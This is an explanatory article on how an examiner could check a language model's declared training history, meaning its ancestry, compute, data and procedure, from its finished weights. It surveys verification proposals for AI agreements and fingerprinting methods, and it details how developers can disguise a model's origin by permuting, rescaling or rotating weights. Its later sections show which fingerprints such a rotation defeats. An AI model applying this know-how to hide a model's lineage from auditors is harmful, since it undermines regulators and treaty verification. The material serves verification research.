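# Judging a Model's Training History When Its Weights May Have Been Disguised

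## What an examiner is asked to establish from finished weights

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and almost everything it can do depends on its weights, a list of numbers that runs to billions in large models. When training ends, the file of weights and a short description of how to combine them make up the whole model, so anyone who has them can run, copy or change it. The file contains no dependable record of where the numbers came from. A developer may publish a statement with the file, for instance that training stayed below a legal limit on computation, but readers have to trust that statement or find a way to check it.

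A model's *training history* consists of its starting weights, the amount of computation used, the data and the training procedure. The *examiner* is the person or body that checks a declared training history. The examiner may have little more than the finished weights, which the developer may have altered to hide their origin.

### How a model gets its weights

Training begins with a program filling the weights with random numbers, called the *random initialization*. Two developers who choose the same design but make separate random draws start with unrelated weights. During *pretraining*, the model then predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A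 common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six operations per weight for each token of training text.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually with far less data than the original training. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or specialize in a field. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from its own random initialization and may have a different design, so it doesn't need to inherit any of the teacher's weights.

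Nearly all large language models use the transformer design. An *embedding* matrix holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors enter the *residual stream*, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds its output to. Each layer has two main parts. The *attention* block moves information between positions in the text. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, and its value and output matrices determine what information passes between them. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and brings the result back to the stream's width. *Normalization* steps rescale the vector to keep its size within a standard range, usually with a learned multiplier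 for each coordinate. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Four kinds of claim

A declaration about a model's past can concern its ancestry, the amount of computation, the data or the procedure.

| Kind of claim | Example of a declaration | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | "We trained this model from scratch." | The developer started from another model's trained weights |
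| Computation | "Training stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP." | A longer run, or an undeclared earlier stage |
| Data | "The training text contained no virology papers." | Such papers in the training set |
| Procedure | "We used only approved training methods." | An undeclared method, such as distillation from another model |

Two models have *shared ancestry* if they descend from the same initial or trained weights. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of this than it looks, since two developers who independently train on the same web text can end up with models that give similar answers.

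The claims also differ in how much of the answer can be read directly from the file. To estimate training computation, an examiner can count the weights but not the training tokens. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 7 billion weights passes 10²⁴ FLOP at about 24 trillion tokens, but a model that stopped at 20 trillion has a file of the same size and layout. The examiner could only tell them apart by the values of the weights.

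"Trained from scratch" is also difficult to establish because it is a negative claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a party can easily supply information to a verification process but will struggle to prove that the information is complete. They also note that declarations are useful because once a party has committed to a specific account, an inspector need only find a discrepancy with it. Similarly, an examiner of weights may be able to contradict one statement about a model's past even when reconstructing all of it is hopeless.

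### Who needs the claims checked

The most demanding case would be an international agreement to limit AI development. None exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft with rules of all four kinds. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all training code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and hand over copies of the model, including the final one, on request.

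A model's ancestry matters because the draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as "post-training" and caps it at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. A developer who spent 5 × 10²³ FLOP improving an old model would break the rule, but could appear to comply by declaring the result new. Developers would be tempted to do this because good old models are free to download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the open-weight gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what the draft would allow any new run. The draft leaves to a future annex the details of how inspectors would use the models they receive for monitoring.

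Interest in such agreements has grown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Regulators have a narrower concern, which is how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order both set thresholds for this, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To apply a threshold reliably, a regulator needs to know the true figure. Licensors care mostly about ancestry. A company that publishes weights on condition that users credit it, or do not sell the result, needs to be able to show that a rival's "new" model is a fine-tuned version of its own.

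### What the verification proposals rely on

The main proposals for verifying an AI agreement rely mostly on hardware, records and people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Developers would declare their weights, data and code under confidentiality protections. An inspector would then re-run randomly chosen segments of the declared training and check that the results roughly match. The inspector would also account for the chips' total activity to rule out undeclared runs.

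None of the six layers starts from a finished model alone, though Baker and colleagues see why someone might want to. They note that testing a public product shows how it behaves, but interested parties may also want to know its training history, such as whether a model is open to misuse because someone fine-tuned its safeguards away or because the safeguards never worked.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cover three goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not performing a large training run, and confirming that model evaluations are authentic. Only the last involves finished weights. Secure hardware would compute a hash of the weights, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and an inspector would compare the hash from the evaluation with the hash from training or deployment. This works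 because the developer wants the hashes to match, but a developer who wants to hide a model's parent can cause a mismatch by altering a single weight. For the looser question of whether one model is a slightly changed version of another, Scher and Thiergart suggest secure audit trails, which somebody has to keep as the work goes on.

Harack and colleagues' main scheme relies on special-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have inspected. They list "model fingerprint attestation" in an appendix of other mechanisms. Newer work takes a similar approach. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) combines network taps with recomputation of declared workloads. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham look for the periodic pattern of training in a facility's electricity use. In simulations,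 they detected at least 96% of undisguised runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

This emphasis makes sense because chips are large, expensive and countable, and a record made during training is far harder to dispute than an inference drawn afterwards. But the approach needs access to the place where training happened, so it is little help with a model trained before the monitoring began or outside its reach. It may also miss small training runs. Baker and colleagues consider only activity that occupies thousands of chips for months, and warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to separate small violations from statistical noise. Fine-tuning somebody else's model can take far less computing than the activity they consider.

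Research on open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, comes closer to the examiner's problem. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review a family of methods under the name *model heritage inference*. These include statistical tests of whether two models had independent training, and a method that reconstructs a family tree from weights alone. A single comparison is cheap, though charting a whole platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of them. The review lists four limits of existing methods:

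- They do not handle models that blend the weights of several parents.
- They neglect links between different designs, such as the link distillation creates.
- They cannot measure how much each of several parents contributed.
- They are not robust enough against people who actively obscure a model's origin.

The examiner's difficulty lies mainly in the second and fourth of these. Developers give little help. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance techniques in the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

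### Access, and how to read a score

An examiner with *white-box* access can inspect every weight and every intermediate value as the model runs. With *black-box* access, the examiner can only send inputs and observe outputs, as a customer would. Black-box access is easier to get but gives weaker evidence of how the model was trained. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for verifying outsourced training, points out that checks on a finished model's behaviour do not by themselves establish that the provider followed the declared process.

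Whatever access the examiner has, a comparison usually produces a score. Suppose a suspect model and its alleged parent get a similarity score of 0.31. To interpret it, the examiner needs to know how unrelated models score, which requires a *null set*, a collection of models known to be unrelated. If 3 of 200 unrelated pairs score 0.31 or higher, the *p-value* is about 0.02, or 4 in 201, because the usual estimate also counts the tested pair. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the two models were unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. An examiner who tested 1,000 honest developers and accused everyone with a p-value of 0.02 or less would expect to accuse about 20 of them.

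*AUROC* is the probability that a test scores a random related pair of models above a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A test with an AUROC of 0.95 ranks 95 of every 100 such comparisons correctly. AUROC is useful for choosing between tests, but it does not measure the strength of the evidence in a particular case or set the score at which an accusation becomes fair.

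### Three grades of disguise

All of this assumes that the developer left the weights alone. One who did not has three options, in rising order of cost.

The disguise that takes the least work is a *function-preserving transformation*, a change to the weights that leaves the model's output the same for every input, up to rounding. A simple example is reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, along with the matrix entries attached to them. This needs no data or training, and afterwards a naive number-by-number comparison with the original may show no resemblance. A black-box test would still return the same result as before.

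Further training is more expensive, since it takes data and chip time, and it changes the model's behaviour as well as its weights. How much of the original remains depends on how long the developer trains. Casper and colleagues report that watermarks, which developers plant so they can recognize a model or its output later, can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning. Other evidence that is only weakly embedded in the weights may be lost the same way.

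The most expensive option is *re-distillation*, in which the developer trains a freshly initialized model to reproduce the existing model's outputs and discards the original. The new model inherits no weights, so it has no ancestry under the definition above, and the claim "we trained this model from scratch" may be true as worded. Any deception is then in the developer's account of the data or the procedure, and a declaration that doesn't mention other models' outputs may contain no false statements. What an examiner can show to be false therefore depends partly on what the declaration form requires developers to disclose.

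The amount of computation a disguise requires also matters because it affects whether monitoring can detect the work. Re-distilling a large model can require a training run big enough for power meters and network taps to detect, whereas one ordinary computer can reorder hidden units quickly, without any instrument in a data centre registering it.

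## Which changes to the weights leave the model's behaviour unchanged

Most function-preserving transformations rely on the fact that multiplying a vector by an invertible matrix T and then by its inverse T⁻¹ leaves the vector unchanged. Where one weight matrix feeds into another, a developer can therefore merge T into the first and T⁻¹ into the second. This changes both matrices but not their combined effect. Usually, however, there is a step between the two matrices, such as an activation function, a position encoding or a normalization. The method then works only if applying T before that step gives the same result as applying it after, so the usable choices of T depend on the step. The set of all weight settings that a developer can reach from one model by a given family of such changes is the model's *orbit* under that family.

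### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

The simplest case has two hidden units and the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the first unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the second computes ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂), and the output is three times the first plus twice the second. On the input (1, 2) the units take the values 1 and 5, so the output is 13. The rewritten network in the table also returns 13.

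| Network | Incoming weights | Bias | Outgoing weight | Value at (1, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unit 1 | 2, −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Original, unit 2 | −1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Rewritten, unit 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Rewritten, unit 2 | 20, −10 | 10 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |

The two networks have different weights at every position, but they return the same output for every input. For example, both return 9 at (1, 0).

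The rewriting first swapped the two units, which doesn't change the output because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. It then multiplied one unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and its outgoing weight by 1/10, and did the same to the other unit with factors of ½ and 2. This scaling preserves the output because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. A negative c would fail because ReLU would then cut off the inputs it used to pass. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) states both rules for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth.

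Reordering hidden units alone gives an enormous number of different sets of weights that behave identically. Each MLP block of LLaMA-2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has 11,008 hidden units. These can be arranged in 11,008 × 11,007 × … × 1 ways, or about 10 to the power 39,700, and a developer can reorder each of the model's 32 blocks separately. An examiner could not try every ordering, but doesn't need to, because units can be matched by their weights.

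Reordering works for any activation function that treats all units alike, but rescaling works for fewer. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), gives the general condition that a linear change before the activation function must have the same effect as some fixed linear change after it. GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, doesn't meet this condition for rescaling. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by about 2.32 (from 0.841 to 1.954), while doubling it from 3 to 6 multiplies the output by about 2.00, so no single rescaling of the outgoing weights can compensate for both.

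Llama and many later models have a gated MLP, which restores part of the freedom to rescale weights. For each hidden unit, it computes a gate value and an "up" value, passes only the gate value through a smooth function called SiLU, multiplies the two, and sends the product through a "down" matrix. Kim (2026) points out in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that, because the up value stays linear until the multiplication, a developer can multiply a unit's up weights by c and divide its down weights by c if the gate weights stay the same. Here c can be any non-zero number, including a negative one. Reordering the units requires moving each unit's gate, up and down weights together.

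*GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that a general rotation, which mixes hidden units with one another, can't be absorbed into the weights of a gated MLP. This is because SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, and multiplying two rotated vectors entry by entry doesn't give the rotation of their original product. Such a rotation needs an extra operation each time the model runs, which an examiner could see in the model's code.

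### Inside an attention head

Each of the parallel heads in an attention block has a value matrix V and an output matrix O, with only a weighted average over positions between them. Averaging is linear, so the developer can replace V by TV and O by OT⁻¹ for any invertible matrix T, and the product OT⁻¹TV is still OV. For a head with 128 dimensions, a common size, T has 16,384 entries to choose. The product OV is an invariant, meaning a quantity that these changes can't alter.

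In older designs, an attention head's query and key matrices, Q and K, can be changed together without affecting the model's behaviour. If x and y are the vectors at two positions, the head scores the pair by xᵀQᵀKy, where ᵀ marks a transpose. Replacing Q by TQ and K by (T⁻¹)ᵀK, for any invertible matrix T, leaves this score unchanged because Tᵀ and (T⁻¹)ᵀ cancel.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and many other current models use, removes most of that freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes xᵀQᵀPKy, where P is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because P sits between T and its inverse, they cancel only if T's transpose commutes with P at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran,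 Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the remaining matrices act on each coordinate pair separately and can only rotate and scale it. The developer can rotate a query pair and the matching key pair by the same angle, then multiply one by some number and divide the other by it. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 for the whole head, compared with 16,384 in the older design.

The developer can also reorder the heads, since the layer adds up their contributions. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. This restricts the possible changes slightly, because a change to a shared matrix has to be undone in every head that uses it.

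### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation of the residual stream changes weights throughout the model, whereas each change described so far stays within one layer. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models by deleting rows and columns, introduced this rotation for transformers under the name "computational invariance".

Normalization is an obstacle to rotating a model's internal vectors without changing its behaviour. Most recent open models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. Rotation preserves length, so rotating a vector before or after the division gives the same result. With the gains, however, the order can matter. For the vector (3, 4) and the gains (2, 1), applying the gains and then a quarter turn gives (−4, 6), but a quarter turn followed by the gains gives (−8, 3).

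The developer therefore has to get the gains out of the way first. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the full rule, which comes to three steps:

1. Multiply each gain into the matrices that read the normalized vector, and set the gain itself to 1.
2. Multiply the embeddings, and every matrix that writes to the stream, by R.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ, which undoes R. These are the query, key, value, gate and up matrices and the final matrix that scores tokens.

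Every component that reads from the stream now receives a rotated vector and rotates it back before using it. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, stresses that the same R has to appear everywhere because all layers share one stream. This still leaves a vast choice of R. Specifying one for a stream 4,096 numbers wide, as in LLaMA-2 7B, takes about 8.4 million numbers.

GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean before rescaling. The subtraction removes the vector's component along the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Most rotations move that direction, so they change the model's behaviour. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. The rotation then leaves behaviour unchanged, but the model's architecture has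 changed along with its weights. Reordering the stream's coordinates requires neither this conversion nor the folding, as long as the gains and any other per-coordinate parameters are reordered in the same way.

### How complete the list is

After ruling out all these families, an examiner needs a completeness theorem to conclude that no function-preserving transformation connects two models. Such a theorem proves that any two weight settings with the same function lie in the same orbit under these transformations.

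Theorems that identify every weight change that preserves a network's behaviour exist for small and idealized networks. Sussmann proved one in 1992 for tanh networks with a single hidden layer. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Sussmann showed that, under mild conditions, sign flips and reorderings of the hidden units are the only changes that do this. Fefferman and Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks, and Kůrková and Kainen proved a related result in 1994 for activation functions that level off at both ends. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues' survey cites a proof that reordering and positive rescaling are the only such changes, except in a degenerate case where two units switch on at the same boundary.

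Deeper ReLU networks can have what Grigsby and colleagues call *hidden symmetries*, changes to the weights that preserve the function without reordering or rescaling units. If a unit's input never rises above zero, the unit is always off, and small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. If two units in neighbouring layers are never on together, the weight between them can usually vary somewhat without changing the function. Grigsby and colleagues proved that when no layer is narrower than the input, a sizeable set of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. Their experiments on randomly initialized networks suggest that the chance of having none falls towards zero as depth increases, but rises towards one as the input and layers widen together.

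Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, have since answered this question for non-degenerate ReLU networks. They translate each network into a formula of many-valued logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1, and prove that two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when one formula can be rewritten as the other using the axioms of that logic. Some of the resulting changes to the network span three or more layers, and some change the number of layers. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) has two hidden layers and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has one, yet they agree for every x. The theorem guarantees that a chain of rewriting steps exists, but it doesn't give an examiner a list of changes to check.

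For transformers, the firm results concern attention. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that reordering heads and applying invertible maps are the only changes that leave the behaviour of a plain multi-head attention layer with generic weights unchanged. Tran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for attention with RoPE. They know of no complete account of such changes across the layers of a deep model.

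Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, claim a complete list of these changes for a class of models that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA. But their list for the full model combines only separate attention changes in each layer. It omits the reordering of MLP units and rotations shared by all layers, even though such rotations preserve the output of any RMSNorm model, so the result is better read as a theorem about attention.

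There are deeper reasons to doubt that anyone will produce a usable list of these changes soon. The theorems for attention assume generic weights and inputs that range over all possible vectors. Trained weights may have special features, such as units that never switch on, and a language model only receives sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Two models could give the same output for every possible text and still differ on vectors that no text produces. A developer could also change the layout of the network. In the two-unit example, replacing the first unit with two copies that have outgoing weights 1 and 2 would make the file longer without changing the output.

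An examiner who fails to find a transformation has therefore ruled out only the families they tested. But if the developer has done nothing else to the model, its outputs still match the parent's almost digit for digit, which independent training would not produce. An examiner who can run both models then has strong evidence of a link before solving for any T.

### What rounding does

All the derivations above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The number 0.3 in the rewritten network has no exact binary form, so the network's output may differ from 13 in the last digit. A factor of 8 instead of 10 would have given 0.375, which a computer stores exactly. Reordering keeps the value of every stored weight and only changes the order of some additions. A rotation introduces more rounding error because it replaces each weight with a rounded sum of many products.

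A single transformation barely changes the model's outputs at ordinary precision. Wang and Wang applied their attention transformations to GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights and found the outputs preserved to machine precision. To test how errors accumulate, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, applied 10,000 random transformations in a row to two small language models. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, changed by less than 0.01. In the two common 16-bit formats, the outputs drifted until the models became unusable, unless each change was made to a high-precision copy of the weights before rounding. The error also depends on T. It stays small when T is a rotation but grows quickly when T stretches some directions much more than others.

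Quantizing to very low precision breaks the equivalence between a model and its rotated copy. Quantization rounds weights to a coarse grid, often with only 16 levels, and rounding a matrix after rotating it gives a different result from rounding it before. Bento and Seabra gave two copies of LLaMA-2 7B the same brief extra training and also learned rotations for one of them. Both copies had a perplexity of 4.08 on a 2,048-token test passage. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the perplexity to 13.22 for the plain copy and 5.45 for the rotated one. An examiner comparing quantized releases therefore can't require their outputs to match.

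Copies that behave identically can also start to behave differently after further modification. Kim rescaled the query and key matrices of a text classifier without changing any of its predictions, then used the size of the gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each version. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model scored 94.84% on a two-way classification task and the other scored 50.92%, which is about chance. Gradient sizes are therefore a poor way to compare a suspect model with its alleged parent unless the examiner first corrects for the scaling.

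### Ordinary reasons for transforming a model

Engineers often apply these transformations, mostly for quantization. One unusually large value forces the rounding grid to cover a wide range, which leaves few levels for the other values. Rotation spreads the large value across many coordinates. For example, if a vector of 4,096 coordinates has a single nonzero value of 64, a suitable rotation gives every coordinate a value of size 1. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to run models in 4-bit arithmetic, folding the normalization gains into neighbouring matrices as described above. *PrismQuant* (2026) uses data to choose one rotation for the whole residual stream, and adds rotations between the value and output matrices. Rescaling has similar uses, such as evening out the ranges of adjacent layers.

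Security is another reason to make such changes. Attackers can hide malicious code in a model's weights, for example in their least significant digits, and some schemes add error correction so that the code survives noise and fine-tuning. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) breaks up such code by shuffling hidden units and attention heads. On Llama-3.2-1B, this changed about 60% of the parameters and had almost no effect on the model's test scores. A company that did this to every model it downloaded would be following good practice, but its copies would not match the originals in a naive comparison of weights.

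Long and colleagues aim to stop anyone from collecting all the layers of a model that many participants train or run together, each holding only some of them. Their system keeps inserting new random transformations at the boundaries between participants, so layers fit together only if they come from the same moment. When the researchers combined mismatched layers and tried to repair the resulting model by fine-tuning, it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch. They acknowledge that people hosting harmful models could use the scheme to escape forensic analysis.

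Even strange-looking weights are weak evidence that someone meant to disguise them. In eight public models, Kim could balance the paired matrices with factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so a head whose queries are a hundred times larger than its keys would stand out, but a compression tool might have left it that way. If an examiner shows that a suspect model's weights are a rotated copy of a public model's, that is very strong evidence of ancestry and refutes a declaration that the developer trained from scratch. It doesn't show that anyone rotated the weights to hide something, because a developer who named the parent model and quantized it with a rotation could have produced the same file.

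## Measurements that the transformations cannot change

An examiner doesn't need to know which transformation a developer applied if it doesn't change the measurement. Many of the changes described above merge a matrix T into one weight matrix and T's inverse into the next, so T cancels in the product of the two weight matrices, such as the attention product OV. The table shows this for T = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2], with semicolons separating rows.

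| | First matrix | Second matrix | Second × first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1 2; 0 1] | [1 0; 3 1] | [1 2; 3 7] |
| Disguised | [2 5; 1 3] | [1 −1; 2 −1] | [1 2; 3 7] |

Seven of the eight weights have changed, but the product has not. Call this product M.

A transformer often has a nonlinear step between the two matrices, in which case M isn't the function that the block computes. M doesn't need to be that function to stay unchanged, because a nonlinear step or a position encoding only narrows the developer's choice of T. If no invertible T can change M, none of the permitted ones can either.

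### From raw weights to products

This approach to identifying language models dates from December 2023, when Zeng, Wang and colleagues posted *HuRef*. They noticed that a model's weights, treated as one long vector, keep almost the same direction after pretraining converges, even through fine-tuning. The cosine between two models' weight vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) should therefore be high when the models share ancestry. However, reordering the weights makes this test fail. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.999 between Llama-2-7B and its fine-tuned descendant Vicuna, but only 0.39 between Llama-2-7B and a reordered copy of itself.

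HuRef defines three *invariant terms*, built from the query–key, value–output and MLP products. For each product M and each pair of tokens in a chosen list, with embeddings x and y, it computes xᵀMy. Including the embeddings also accounts for changes to the residual stream. If a developer rotates the stream by R, the embeddings become Rx and Ry and the product becomes RMRᵀ. Because Rᵀ is the inverse of R, the rotations cancel and xᵀMy does not change.

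HuRef is still competitive. In a test in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), it identified the right base model for all 48 modified models. But its result depends on which tokens are chosen. In *SELF* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for token sequences that would make two unrelated models, Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look alike. After 100 rounds, they had raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. An examiner should therefore fix the token list before seeing the suspect model, and should not accept one from the accuser.

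### Spectra of the attention products

Later methods describe each product by its *singular values* instead of using tokens. A 2-by-2 matrix turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and its singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's two axes. Rotating the input or the output doesn't change these lengths. In the example above, the disguise raises the larger singular value of the first matrix from 2.4 to 6.2 but leaves that of M at 7.9.

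GhostSpec, a method by Wang and colleagues, compares two models using the singular values of the query–key and value–output products in every layer. It keeps the largest values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between the models. It can skip layers when pairing them, so it also works on models of different depths. Wang and colleagues tested it on 55 pairs built around Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Its F1 score, which combines the share of related pairs it found with the share of flagged pairs that were related, was 0.987, but they had tuned the threshold on the same pairs.

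They also checked whether the products were necessary. For a reordered and rescaled copy of Llama-2-7B-chat, the singular values of the separate attention matrices gave a similarity of 0.26, while those of the products gave 0.976, the highest score the formula can return.

SELF adds *eigenvalues*, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it doesn't change. Unlike singular values, eigenvalues are preserved only when the same rotation acts on both sides of the matrix, as a rotation of the residual stream does to a query–key product. Swapping the two rows of M leaves its singular values at 7.94 and 0.13, but changes its eigenvalues from 7.87 and 0.13 to 5.19 and −0.19. Using both can therefore distinguish models whose singular values match.

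The full SELF fingerprint has 4,096 numbers: 256 singular values and 256 eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. When Zhang, Xu and Zheng reordered the stream coordinates of OPT-1.3B, the copy was 0.005 from the original. Random invertible maps in the query and key matrices of the first eight layers gave a distance of 0.026. The ten unrelated models they compared with Llama2-7B were all at least 34 away from it. On LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models, SELF classified 99.6% of cases correctly.

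The two teams disagree about whether the value–output product helps. Wang and colleagues got the widest gap between related and unrelated models by using it together with the query–key product. Zhang, Xu and Zheng did best with query–key alone, where the nearest unrelated model was 11.3 further away than the most distant related one. With value–output alone, their two groups overlapped. But Wang and colleagues compared group averages, while Zhang, Xu and Zheng compared the worst cases, which matter more to an examiner who has to judge a single developer.

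In a gated MLP, a developer can reorder the rows of the gate matrix but can't rescale them. Reordering is a special case of rotation, so it leaves the gate matrix's singular values unchanged, and measuring them doesn't require a second matrix. In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues built a fingerprint from these values in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*. They chose the gate matrix for the more practical reason that it separated models better than the up or down matrix did. They calculate how evenly the singular values are spread in each layer, average the results within eight depth bands, and take the squared correlation between two models' eight numbers. On 120 pairs, the AUROC was 0.987. They didn't test any function-preserving transformation, so only the algebra supports the fingerprint's resistance to them.

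### Comparing the products entry by entry

A spectrum is only a summary of a product. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the products themselves, using what they call *centered residual signatures*. The method, published in August 2026, has five steps:

1. For each block, multiply the MLP's output matrix by its input matrix (down by up in a gated MLP). This gives the *branch product*, which has one row and one column for each coordinate of the residual stream.
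2. Remove the part proportional to the identity matrix, by subtracting the average of the diagonal entries from each of them. For M this average is 4, which leaves [−3 2; 3 3].
3. Divide by the length of what remains, here √31, so that only its direction counts.
4. Take the cosine between every block of one model and every block of the other, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total.
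5. Average the cosines of the matched blocks.

The second step removes a component that training produces even in unrelated models. In a network with a residual stream, training pushes each branch product towards a multiple of the identity. Thakur and Khoury used this pattern to pair every input matrix with its output matrix in a 24-layer network, but they got only 3% right in a similar network without the skip connections that form the stream. A test based on this component alone had an AUROC of 0.417, worse than guessing. Removing the component cut the average similarity between independently trained GPT-2 models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

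The centered signatures had an AUROC of 1.0 on two benchmarks, both made of small models. The first had 52 pairs of 16-layer MLPs. In 30 of the pairs, one model was a fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or slightly perturbed descendant of the other. The other 22 pairs were unrelated, including six with distilled students, which inherit no weights. The second benchmark had 45 pairs of GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights, and 21 of those pairs were related.

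Plain weight cosine also had an AUROC of 1.0 on both before the researchers disguised the models. After they reordered the hidden units of the MLP networks, its AUROC fell to 0.86, and adding rescaling lowered it to 0.80. The gap between the average scores of related and unrelated pairs shrank from 76 standard deviations to about 2. The centered signatures kept their AUROC of 1.0 and a gap of 53 throughout. On the GPT-2 models, weight cosine still ranked every pair correctly after reordering, but its gap fell from 31 to 0.8. Thakur and Khoury also shuffled the hidden units in descendants of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights. This lowered the weight cosine by at least 0.93 and changed the centered score by less than one ten-millionth.

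Splitting a hidden unit into two copies also leaves the branch product unchanged, because the copies' contributions add up to the original unit's. A method that matches hidden units one to one would leave one copy unmatched.

For a more realistic test, Thakur and Khoury compared LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996, and CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored 0.336. The other seven models were unrelated: OpenLLaMA (two versions), Baichuan (two versions), Amber, InternLM and Yi. The paper's text reports all seven scores as below 0.00005 in absolute value, but its table lists 0.0004 for the first OpenLLaMA. Either way, all seven are far below CodeLlama. But with only seven unrelated models in the null set, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 8, however wide the gap.

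### When the residual stream is rotated

Those tests changed only the inside of a block. A rotation of the residual stream acts outside the block and turns M into RMRᵀ. Thakur and Khoury contradict themselves about the effect of this rotation. They write in the main text that it would cancel in the branch product, but they write in the limitations section that it preserves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and destroys the similarity of the centered part.

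The limitations section is right. A quarter turn changes M from [1 2; 3 7] to [7 −3; −2 1]. The trace, singular values and eigenvalues stay the same and the models behave identically, but the cosine between the two centered matrices is −0.97. In a stream with thousands of coordinates, a random rotation gives a cosine near 0, so a disguised copy would look like an unrelated model.

A developer can apply any rotation to models such as LLaMA and Mistral without changing the output by first folding the learned gains into the neighbouring matrices, as *SliceGPT* and *QuaRot* do for ordinary engineering reasons. The same section is therefore wrong to play down the danger on the grounds that the gains prevent this. They do so only in some designs. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* gives the example of models that normalize a block's output, with learned gains, before adding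 it to the stream.

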